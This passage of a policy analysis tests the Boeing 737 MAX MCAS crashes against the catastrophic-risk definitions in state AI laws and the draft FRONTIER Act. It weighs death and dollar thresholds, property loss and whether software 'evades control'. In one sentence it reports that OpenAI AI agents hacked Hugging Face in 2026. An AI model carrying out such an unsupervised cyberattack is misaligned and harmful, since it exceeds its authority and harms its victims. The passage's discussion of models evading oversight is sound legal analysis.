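The grounding accounts for $21.2 billion, or 91 per cent of the total. This share is too high if the confidential settlements were large, and assuming different average settlements for the other 343 victims would show how far it could fall.

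| Average settlement per victim | All settlements | New total | Share from the grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.3 billion | $23.8 billion | 89% |
| $5 million | $1.7 billion | $25.2 billion | 84% |
| $35.65 million, the average of the three verdicts | $12.2 billion | $35.7 billion | 60% |

The figure in the last row is almost certainly far too high, because it is calculated as if every family received as much as those who won before a Chicago jury. Even with that figure, the grounding would account for most of the money.

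The percentage split is somewhat uncertain because the pandemic would have caused part of the factory cost in 2020 even if the MAX had never crashed. If all $5 billion of abnormal production cost were excluded, the grounding would still account for 88 per cent of the remaining total.

The grounding would not have happened without the crashes, but a crash does not always lead to a grounding. The MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash in 2018. Boeing made a net profit of $3.4 billion in the quarter of the accident, and its shares reached their $440 high four months later. Within four months of the second crash and the grounding, Boeing had recorded a $6.1 billion liability to its airline customers.

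## Whether the crashes fit the wording of the AI laws

The crashes probably would not qualify as a catastrophe under the AI laws, even if MCAS had been the kind of AI model the laws cover. They were large enough to meet the casualty and dollar figures, but the definition has other requirements that they would be unlikely to meet.

### California's definition and its two copies

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to either of these harms:

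- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured
- more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
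- evade the control of its developer or its user

A model could therefore contribute to hundreds of deaths and still fall outside the definition. For example, if a faulty update led a hospital network's AI model to recommend fatal drug doses, the casualties might easily exceed the threshold, but the model would have done none of the things the definition lists.

A "catastrophic risk", as the act defines it, exists before anyone is hurt. The act also uses the term "critical safety incident", which includes any harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true. Whether the crashes fit this wording therefore depends on what risk Boeing created by putting MCAS into service, and whether that risk caused the deaths.

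The act does not ban models for posing a catastrophic risk. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended definition matches California's almost word for word, and is set out in full in a briefing by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to the other two.

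| State | Law | Last step | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Became law on 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | Governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Legislature sent it to the governor on 26 June 2026 | 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In December 2026, only California's law was in force. The California, New York and Illinois laws differ mainly in procedure. Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and only Illinois requires outside audits. The comparison below uses California's wording, which the other two states followed.

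### How lawmakers settled on 50 people and a billion dollars

California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered either "mass casualties", without giving a number, or at least $500 million of damage, a lower figure than SB 53's. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

SB 53's casualty threshold fell as the bill moved through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and dated 11 September, gives the figure as 50.

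New York made the same change a few months later. The threshold in its original RAISE Act was 100 or more people, and the amended act lowered it to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| Version | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Scope of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of damage | Varied with the kind of harm |
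| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages | Specified conduct by the model |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident |

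Halving the casualty figure widened the California definition, although most of the other late changes narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. The legislature dropped the planned audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It also specified that a fall in the value of shares or other ownership stakes does not count as lost property.

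Lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 makes no difference to the MAX, since the smaller of the two crashes killed 157 people. The removal of two phrases by September matters much more. "Rights in money" would have covered most of the airlines' losses, and "course of conduct" would have covered the sale of the same defective design to dozens of airlines.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill that used the same fifty-death and billion-dollar figures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They later split up the draft and introduced its safety rules on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act.

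The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, keeps the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds and the single-incident requirement. Like California's law, it counts intangible property but not lost equity value. It adds cyber weapons to the listed weapons. It also treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt, whereas California's law requires a death or an injury.

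The bill had not passed by December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. After the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan began reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), who cited Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

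The main change concerns the states. The July version would have blocked them from adding their own duties on matters such as audits and incident reports. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the new version will almost certainly have to be introduced in the next Congress.

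### One incident or two

The rest of this test treats MCAS as a frontier model and Boeing as its developer. Each crash meets the fifty-death threshold on its own, so whether they count as one incident or two matters only for the billion-dollar threshold.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two crashes as a single incident. The same software did the same thing on both aircraft for the same reason. Insurers often face this question because many policies cap the payment for each "occurrence". Many American courts count occurrences by their cause, so one defect that injures people in several places can be a single occurrence. SB 53 also has a clause that calls for a liberal reading of the act.

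The stronger argument is that the crashes were two incidents. The act defines an incident by what the model does, and MCAS acted on two aircraft in two countries, 132 days apart, after unrelated sensor failures. The bill's history also supports counting two, because the legislature removed the phrase "course of conduct", which describes a company's continued sale of a defective design well.

However, the answer changes less than one might expect.

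| How to count | Deaths | Value of aircraft destroyed | Airlines' losses from the grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 alone | 189 | About $0.05 billion | None |
| Ethiopian 302 alone | 157 | About $0.05 billion | About $9.2 billion |
| Both as one incident | 346 | About $0.1 billion | About $9.2 billion |

The loss of the two aircraft comes to a tenth of the billion-dollar threshold, so if only physical damage counts, the crashes fall short even when treated as one incident. They would also have fallen short of SB 1047's $500 million threshold. If the cost of the grounding counts, the Ethiopian crash exceeds the billion-dollar threshold without Lion Air.

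The Ethiopian crash set off the grounding, and the earlier crash explains why regulators reacted so strongly. They probably acted on the resemblance between the two and would have kept the MAX flying if the Ethiopian crash had been the only one. But a loss can arise from an event even if it has other causes, so the losses from the grounding can still count as arising from the Ethiopian crash.

### Whether an airline's losses are lost property

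Whether the crashes pass the billion-dollar threshold depends almost entirely on what counts as "property". SB 53 defines it as "tangible or intangible property", which does little to clarify the term. Intangible property usually means things like patents, trademarks, debts and rights under a contract.

Two of the airlines' losses might count as damage to or loss of property. Airlines that already had MAXs could not fly them, and airlines that had ordered MAXs did not get them on time. The late deliveries might count because an order is a contract, and the right to receive an aircraft on an agreed date is worth money. Boeing put the compensation for both losses at about $9.2 billion, so the incident would pass the billion-dollar threshold if as little as 11 per cent of that counted.

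The best textual argument for counting such losses is that legislators excluded falls in the value of equity. They would have had no reason to do so if "property" covered only physical damage. They excluded no other kind of financial loss, which suggests that other kinds can count.

This argument has a weakness, because lawmakers often add exclusions just to be safe. The committee's September analysis lists the equity exclusion among changes meant to address opponents' concerns, and a worried company may well ask for an exclusion it does not strictly need.

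The deletion of "rights in money", however, suggests a narrower reading of "property". If "property" already included every financial loss, removing those words achieved nothing, and courts generally assume that an edit had some purpose. California's courts also distinguish damage to property from purely economic loss in other settings. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that businesses that lost trade because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles could not sue for negligence, since the leak had not damaged their property or injured them. An airline whose aircraft are delivered late is in a rather similar position.

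An airline with a grounded aircraft has a better claim, since it owned a physical thing and could not use it. The standard liability policy that American businesses buy treats loss of use of tangible property as property damage, even if nothing has harmed the thing itself. Leases suggest what the lost use was worth. A new airliner commonly rents for a bit under 1 per cent of its value each month, and there were just under 400 MAXs in service:

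```
$50 million × 0.7% per month × 12 months = $4.2 million per aircraft
$4.2 million × 400 aircraft               = about $1.7 billion
```

This covers only the first year of the grounding, before the pandemic made airliners much less useful. At these rates, the value of the lost use passed a billion dollars after about seven months.

Another possible obstacle is the exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government. The FAA's grounding order was lawful federal activity, so a developer could argue that the losses came from the order. That is probably a bad argument, because the danger came from MCAS and the government only responded to it. The exclusion also could not apply to losses from grounding orders in China, Europe and elsewhere.

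The case for counting Boeing's own costs toward the billion-dollar figure is the weakest. An idle factory has not been destroyed, and a forecast that future aircraft will earn less is close to the loss of equity value that the act excludes. Boeing owed fines and compensation because of the harm, so counting them would often count the same harm twice.

The Ethiopian crash arguably meets the billion-dollar figure because of the loss of use of grounded aircraft. The Lion Air crash does not, because airlines kept flying the MAX afterwards.

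### Contribution and foreseeability

"Materially contribute" is the easiest condition for the crashes to meet. It does not require a sole or main cause, so the bad sensor repair and the crews' mistakes don't matter here. The act excludes harm from a model working alongside other software only if the model made no material contribution, and MCAS clearly made one on both flights.

Strictly, the act refers to the contribution of the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Boeing designed MCAS, installed it on the MAX and delivered the aircraft, so this wording does not change the result.

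The two crashes differ in how foreseeable they were. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 was probably foreseeable, though a court could disagree. Lawyers normally ask what a reasonable person in the same position should have foreseen, and Boeing had the 2012 simulator test as a warning. Before the crash, Boeing could have argued that it had followed the standard method and found no catastrophic risk, and that the FAA had accepted its "major" rating.

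By March 2019, after the Lion Air crash and the FAA's TARAM forecast of more, there was little left to argue about.

The act also requires the risk to be "material" but sets no probability for that word. Under the FAA's assumption about crews, the chance of another crash in the months before a software fix was about one in 100. That would be hard to call immaterial, since nearly every MAX flight carried more than 50 people.

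The billion-dollar loss also had to be foreseeable. Any airliner maker knows that a dangerous defect can ground a fleet, and Boeing had direct experience of this because regulators grounded its 787 for about three months in 2013 after battery failures. Few people would have predicted that the MAX would be grounded for twenty months, but seven months would have been enough to reach the billion-dollar figure.

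### Weapons, crimes and evasion

The deaths and losses count only if the model did one of the things the laws list. MCAS did not help anyone with a weapon, and it did not carry out a cyberattack, since no one broke into or disrupted a computer system.

#### Murder without a murderer

The clause on crimes takes longer to rule out. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew it into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. If a person deliberately did what MCAS did, repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, that would also be murder.

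The comparison fails on intent. Murder in California requires malice, meaning an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for life. MCAS was responding to what looked like a stall. A person who mistakenly pushed the column forward because of a broken gauge would be guilty of involuntary manslaughter at worst, which is not one of the listed crimes.

It makes more sense for a court to imagine a person with the same information and the same goal as the model than to look only at outward conduct. A court could ignore intent on the ground that software has no state of mind, but then nearly any fatal accident involving an unsupervised model would count as murder, and the list of four crimes would hardly limit anything.

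The crashes would have fit SB 1047 more easily. Its equivalent clause covered crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and human oversight had only to be "limited". A person who kept forcing an airliner's nose down because of one gauge's reading, when a second available gauge disagreed, might well be grossly negligent. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered serious or violent felonies committed with limited human intervention. By September, the clause covered four named crimes committed with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

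The crashes also do not meet the last requirement, a lack of human intervention. MCAS started without a command, but two pilots were in the cockpit, and on the Lion Air flight the captain intervened about twenty times to reverse it.

#### Whether MCAS evaded its users

Of the three clauses, only the one on evading control has a real chance of covering the crashes. It applies to a model that evades the control of its developer *or* its user. MCAS did not evade Boeing's control, since it ran exactly as the company had specified. The act does not define "user", but the pilots are the natural candidates, and they were trying to stop MCAS.

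The argument that MCAS evaded the pilots' control is fairly strong. The software kept restarting five seconds after they trimmed against it, and pulling back on the column did not stop it. If an AI agent resumed deleting someone's files five seconds after each order to stop, most people would say that it had escaped the user's control, even if they learned that the developer had built it that way.

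However, MCAS never prevented a pilot from switching it off, and the cutout switches worked every time a crew used them. It reactivated on a timer, not by detecting the pilots' resistance and finding a way around it.

To "evade" something ordinarily means to escape or avoid it, usually by effort or trickery. The surrounding parts of SB 53 fit this meaning, since they refer to models that circumvent oversight mechanisms and models that use deceptive techniques to subvert a developer's controls. This makes the narrower reading more likely, although one of the act's opening findings mentions "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, which gives the broader reading some support.

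Lion Air 610 is a stronger case than the Ethiopian crash on evasion but a weaker one on foreseeability. The Lion Air crew did not know what they were fighting or which switches would stop it. The Ethiopian crew found the switches, which stopped the system until they turned the power back on.

#### Loss of control as a reporting trigger

SB 53 also counts a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident, and this category fits the crashes better. It has no minimum number of victims or dollar figure, and it does not require the model to evade anyone. SB 53 uses a different phrase for evasion, which suggests that loss of control is broader.

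The loss-of-control clause may not apply, because the pilots lost control of the aircraft and it is debatable whether anyone lost control of MCAS. If it does apply, a single injured passenger would have been enough to require a report.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. Counted from the Lion Air crash, that period would have ended on 13 November 2018. Boeing had already described MCAS to airlines by then, so a 15-day deadline would not have hurried it much. The 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois would have ended on 1 November. All three states also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death. With hundreds of other MAXs in the air, that rule would very likely have applied as soon as Boeing understood what had happened.

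### Whether MCAS was AI at all

MCAS was not a frontier model, although it has been treated as one in the test so far. The more interesting question is whether it was AI at all.

SB 53 defines an AI model as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that affect physical or virtual environments. MCAS fits most of this definition, since it was machine-based, took in data, had an objective that Boeing's engineers had given it, and produced output that moved the airliner's horizontal stabilizer. It is less clear that MCAS could "infer" how to generate that output.

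The act requires a system to infer *how to generate* its output, and MCAS did not do this. Engineers had set the threshold, the rate and the distance in advance. The same inputs would always produce the same commands, and a person with Boeing's specification and a calculator could have worked out every one. MCAS did infer something in a loose sense, since it used the angle of a small vane to treat the aircraft as close to a stall.

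If a fixed rule like this counted as inference, a household thermostat would be AI too, because it also reads a sensor, serves an objective and changes its surroundings.

Developers of a modern AI model adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well on its training data. Unlike with MCAS, nobody writes the rules that connect a given input to a given output, so such models are hard to check in advance. MCAS was easy to check by comparison, and the failure lay in what Boeing assumed about sensors and pilots.

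Even if MCAS counted as an AI model, it would not meet the rest of the definition of a frontier model. A frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. Its training must also have used more than 10^26 computing operations. MCAS was not trained on any data and had only one task. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to foundation models regardless of how many operations their training took, but they would not cover MCAS, because it was not a foundation model.

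The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms connected with AI, lists the MAX crashes among its earliest entries. That is sensible, since developers can learn from automation failures that did not involve machine learning, but the listing does not affect what the statutes cover.

The EU's AI Act is clearer about fixed rules. Its definition of an AI system also depends on inference, and according to the act's introductory text, the definition should not cover systems that only carry out operations under rules defined by people. MCAS is an almost perfect example of such a system.

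The EU act also handles size differently. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. If MCAS had been an AI system, a single death in either crash would have been enough to meet it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, also contrasts the high thresholds in American bills with the EU's broader categories of harm.

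The EU's reporting duty would still not have applied to Boeing, because the act mostly leaves aviation to aviation law. It lists the EU's aviation safety regulation, as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft, among the product laws to which most of the act's duties do not apply directly. For aviation generally, it requires the European Commission to take its requirements for high-risk AI into account when writing new safety rules. The regulators who dealt with MCAS would therefore also oversee an AI system in an airliner's flight controls.

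### The result, clause by clause

The table applies California's wording to each crash. Every row except the last two assumes that MCAS was a covered model.

| Condition | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident | Met | Met | 189 and 157 deaths |
| More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property in a single incident | Not met | Arguable | Whether the lost use of grounded aircraft is a loss of property |
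| Developer's conduct materially contributed | Met | Met | MCAS trimmed both aircraft into a dive |
| Foreseeable and material risk | Arguable, probably met | Met | What Boeing should have concluded before the first crash |
| Help with a weapon | Not met | Not met | No weapon |
| Unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime | Not met | Not met | No malice, and pilots kept intervening |
| Evading the control of developer or user | Arguable, probably not met | Arguable, but weaker | Whether restarting after each pilot input is "evading" |
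| An AI model, able to infer | Not met | Not met | Boeing's engineers wrote the rule |
| A frontier model | Not met | Not met | No training and only one task |

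## What the case shows about the two figures

Either crash alone exceeds the AI laws' casualty threshold of 50 people. The Ethiopian crash may also exceed their property threshold of one billion dollars, if the lost use of grounded aircraft counts. But MCAS did nothing on the laws' list of dangerous conduct, unless restarting after each pilot input counts as evading control. A disaster can therefore be several times larger than the definition requires and still fall outside it.

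### How easily software can reach the lines

Lawmakers put the two figures next to biological weapons and models that escape human control, but much simpler software has already contributed to deaths on this scale. MCAS was a short set of rules that compared one sensor reading with a threshold, and it contributed to two crashes within five months that each killed more than fifty people. Nobody attacked the aircraft, and the software did what Boeing had specified.

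MCAS could do so much damage because Boeing gave it control of the stabilizer on aircraft that carried more than 150 people, and it could use that control repeatedly. The same software in a flight simulator would have hurt nobody. The AI laws select models by the computing power used to train them, which doesn't indicate what a customer will later connect them to.

The crashes are much weaker evidence about how often such disasters happen. People study the MAX because it went so badly, and many other automated systems with similar authority have never killed anyone. Even without that bias, one event gives only a very rough estimate of a rate. If one such disaster happens in a given period, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the average number per period runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. Counting the crashes as two events gives a proportionally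 narrower interval, from 0.24 to 7.2, but both came from the same defect, so they aren't independent.

The case is a good reason to include dull failures in a risk assessment, but it is almost no help in estimating their probability.

### The harm levels developers set for themselves

If a few software rules and a faulty sensor can cause more than fifty deaths, that threshold may be too low to distinguish catastrophes peculiar to AI. Some AI companies have set much higher harm thresholds in their own safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, but a few also specify how much harm they are meant to prevent.

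The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set the bar high deliberately, so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and added that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. In 2023, Anthropic gave the same two magnitudes as an example of catastrophe in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since, and the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026 and relies on a safety roadmap and published risk reports.

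Other documents have used figures closer to the laws'. The table compares them by size alone, ignoring the kinds of conduct each one covers.

| Document | People | Money | Did the crashes reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state AI laws | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Each crash, on deaths |
| OpenAI's framework for complying with the laws, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Each crash, on deaths |
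| xAI's policy, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion in damages | Each crash, on deaths |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill, July 2026 | 100 or more deaths, or 500 or more serious injuries | $1 billion or more in property damage | Each crash, on deaths |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Neither crash, nor both together |

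The MAX crashes fall well short of the last row. If "thousands" begins at 2,000, the death toll would have to be almost six times as high. If "hundreds of billions" begins at $200 billion, Boeing's $23.4 billion is about an eighth of that amount. Adding the whole fall in Boeing's share value would bring the total only to $97 billion, and would count many of the same losses twice.

The gap is smaller if deaths are counted per defect instead of per crash. FAA engineers forecast about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. At the average of 173 deaths in the two actual crashes, that comes to about 2,600 deaths, which would reach OpenAI's higher level. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident, as the state laws do, so the deaths could be added together instead of counted separately for each crash.

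The laws' low figures are easier to defend given what they trigger. In California they mostly determine which risks a developer must write about and which disasters it must report. These duties are much less burdensome than withholding a model, so a lower threshold makes sense. OpenAI uses its higher threshold to decide when a model needs much stronger safeguards, which can be expensive.

OpenAI now uses both levels. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, adopts the laws' figures, though it refers to "fatalities" where the laws also count serious injuries. It also states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The two levels differ by a factor of at least 40 in casualties and 200 in dollars. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework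 the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

The higher level may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met that version's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

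xAI has moved away from figures of its own. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) concentrated on events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, and only if they came from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The version from that December quoted California's definition in a footnote. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes four areas of risk (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) without saying how many deaths or dollars make a harm severe.

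The fifty-death and billion-dollar thresholds in AI law are too low to separate AI catastrophes from ordinary disasters by size. Raising them would not solve this, because a large enough chemical leak or dam failure would also exceed the higher thresholds. Only the list of conduct in the definition is specific to AI.

### Malfunctions and the list of conduct

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* recounts that AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, in the summer of 2026. The hack looks like the unsupervised cyberattack that the laws list, but public accounts report no deaths and nothing like a billion dollars of damage. The MAX crashes reached both figures but did not involve the conduct that the laws list.

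The laws require more than the death or damage figures, so a plain malfunction does not meet the definition just by passing one of them. Suppose a city uses a general-purpose model to dispatch ambulances, and the model misreads a data feed for one night. Help arrives late and sixty patients die. The deaths exceed the fifty-death figure, but the developer would probably have no catastrophic risk to assess and no critical safety incident to report.

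California's legislators did consider malfunctions. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), they found that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The first two are mainly malicious uses, which leaves loss of control as the malfunction they had in mind. Given the definition as well, they probably meant to cover a model that stops obeying people, but not one that obeys and gets things wrong.

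The companies' definitions of loss of control are somewhat wider than the law's. OpenAI's framework for complying with the laws defines it as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and gives evasion as one example. xAI's 2026 framework uses nearly the same words. MCAS comes closer to this wording than to the law's, because the Lion Air pilots could not reliably direct the trim even though switches existed that would have stopped it. But xAI also calls loss-of-control scenarios speculative, and its example is a superintelligent system escaping its developers.

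There is a decent argument for leaving malfunctions out of the definition. Negligence and product liability law already apply to defective products, and aircraft and medicines have their own regulators. A definition that covered every fatal error by an AI model would duplicate existing law and regulation and overwhelm the state with reports about matters it has no expertise in. The MAX case partly supports this argument, because the FAA had authority over MCAS and a California emergency office would have been a poor substitute.

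The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because customers can install them in places that no specialist regulator supervises. Aviation also shows that a regulator with full authority can approve a dangerous design when the manufacturer describes it incompletely.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would handle malfunctions differently. The group's model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly. The group's summary of what counts as catastrophic harm lists sizes of harm and disruption of critical infrastructure, but no types of conduct.

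The bill also measures harm per event or over any 12 months, so the two MAX crashes, 132 days apart, would count together whether or not they were one incident. More usefully, the rule would catch a fault that kills a few people at a time. The ambulance model would fall short of 100 deaths after its one bad night, but would reach that figure if the same thing happened again within 12 months. MCAS would still be exempt, since the bill excludes narrow, single-task tools.

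### What the lines imply about the value of a life

One billion dollars divided by 50 deaths is $20 million per death. If the two figures are meant to mark equally bad events, then one death counts the same as $20 million in property damage. The US Department of Transportation has its own official figure for the value of preventing a death, which it uses to decide how much a safety measure is worth.

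Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people will pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses that value, for a base year of 2025, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date.

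| Source of the two figures | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's July 2025 draft, xAI in 2025, the Future of Life Institute | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| US Department of Transportation | 1 | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
| The state AI laws as enacted | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, taking the lowest reading | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |

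At the official value of $14.2 million per statistical life, a billion dollars corresponds to about 70 deaths. California's legislators started with a threshold of 100 deaths, which was too high to match the dollar threshold, and made a late change to 50, which is too low. Both mismatches are modest. Fifty deaths would match a billion dollars at $20 million per life, about 40 per cent above the official value, and economists disagree about the value of a statistical life by more than that.

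The mismatch is larger for injuries, which count the same as deaths toward the fifty-casualty figure. If preventing a serious injury were worth a tenth as much as preventing a death, preventing 50 serious injuries would be worth $71 million, about a fourteenth of the billion-dollar figure.

Applying the official value to the MAX gives the following:

```
346 deaths × $14.2 million = $4.9 billion
189 deaths × $14.2 million = $2.7 billion   (Lion Air 610)
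157 deaths × $14.2 million = $2.2 billion   (Ethiopian 302)
```

The total would be $3.7 billion at the department's values for the years of the crashes ($10.5 million for 2018 and $10.9 million for 2019). The known compensation for deaths is $1.1 billion, though the confidential settlements could raise it substantially.

If deaths were converted to dollars and added to property damage, each crash would exceed a billion dollars from the deaths alone, and nobody would need to argue about whether a grounded airliner is lost property. A combined total would also cover some disasters that fall below both legal thresholds. For example, an event that killed 40 people and destroyed $600 million of property would amount to about $1.17 billion at the official value of a life.

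The laws do not state that the fifty-death and billion-dollar thresholds are equivalent, and there are reasons to treat them differently. Insurance can replace property, so a legislature may reasonably accept a larger loss of it before intervening. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* describes the department's value of a statistical life as a tool for assessing the benefits of preventing deaths, for example when deciding whether a guardrail is worth building. That value does not measure what a bereaved family has lost. The three juries in the Ethiopian cases awarded an average of almost $36 million.

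The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, makes it harder to avoid putting a dollar value on a death. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anyone who applies that test has to compare money with deaths somehow, and the bill doesn't set a dollar value for doing so.

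The relation between the two figures will also change over time. The department's value for a life rose by 35 per cent between 2018 and 2025. At that pace it would reach $20 million around 2033, when 50 deaths would briefly be valued at a billion dollars. California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers every year, but this review does not cover the two harm figures. The FRONTIER Act would likewise let an official raise the thresholds for computing power and company size, but not the harm figures.

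### Harm and the response to harm

The crashes destroyed about $100 million worth of aircraft, a tenth of the billion-dollar figure. More than $21 billion of Boeing's costs followed from the grounding, which was meant to prevent further crashes. If the lost use of aircraft counts as property loss, most of the loss measured against the billion-dollar figure will come from that precaution.

Measured in dollars, the Lion Air crash (about $50 million) looks trivial beside the Ethiopian one (about $9.2 billion, including the airlines' losses). But the Lion Air crash killed more people, and the weaker response to it probably led to the 157 deaths in the Ethiopian crash.

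A rough comparison shows how expensive the response was. Suppose airlines had kept flying the 400 existing MAXs without changes for the 616 days of the American grounding, and crashes had continued at the earlier rate of two per million flight hours.

```
400 aircraft × 616 days × 8 hours   = about 2 million hours
2 million hours × 2 per million     = about 4 crashes
4 crashes × 173 deaths              = about 690 deaths
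690 deaths × $14.2 million          = about $9.8 billion
```

On these assumptions, the grounding cost Boeing about twice the value of the lives it saved. That does not make it a mistake, because passengers might have refused to fly on the MAX anyway, and regulators didn't know in March 2019 that the repair would take twenty months. Boeing's costs also include compensation paid to airlines, so they overstate the loss to society. But the comparison shows that response costs are a bad proxy for harm. They depend on how many customers use a product and how long a repair takes, neither of which measures how many people the defect would have killed.

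A rule that counted the losses from withdrawing a product could also discourage caution. A developer that withdrew a faulty model from thousands of businesses might push its own incident over the billion-dollar threshold, while one that left the model running would stay below it until something worse happened. The incentive is probably weak, because crossing the threshold in California mainly brings a duty to report, and lawsuits and lost customers cost far more than reporting.

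The dollar line has a reasonable defense. Airlines had paid for aircraft they could not use, and it made little difference to them whether the immediate reason was a crash or a government order. Boeing's software harmed people outside the company by causing disruption on that scale. A legislature might well want to know about any AI failure that could force so many businesses to stop work. If so, it would do better to say this directly, as the Future of Life Institute does by listing disruption of critical infrastructure separately from property damage.

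### How far an airliner is a guide to AI

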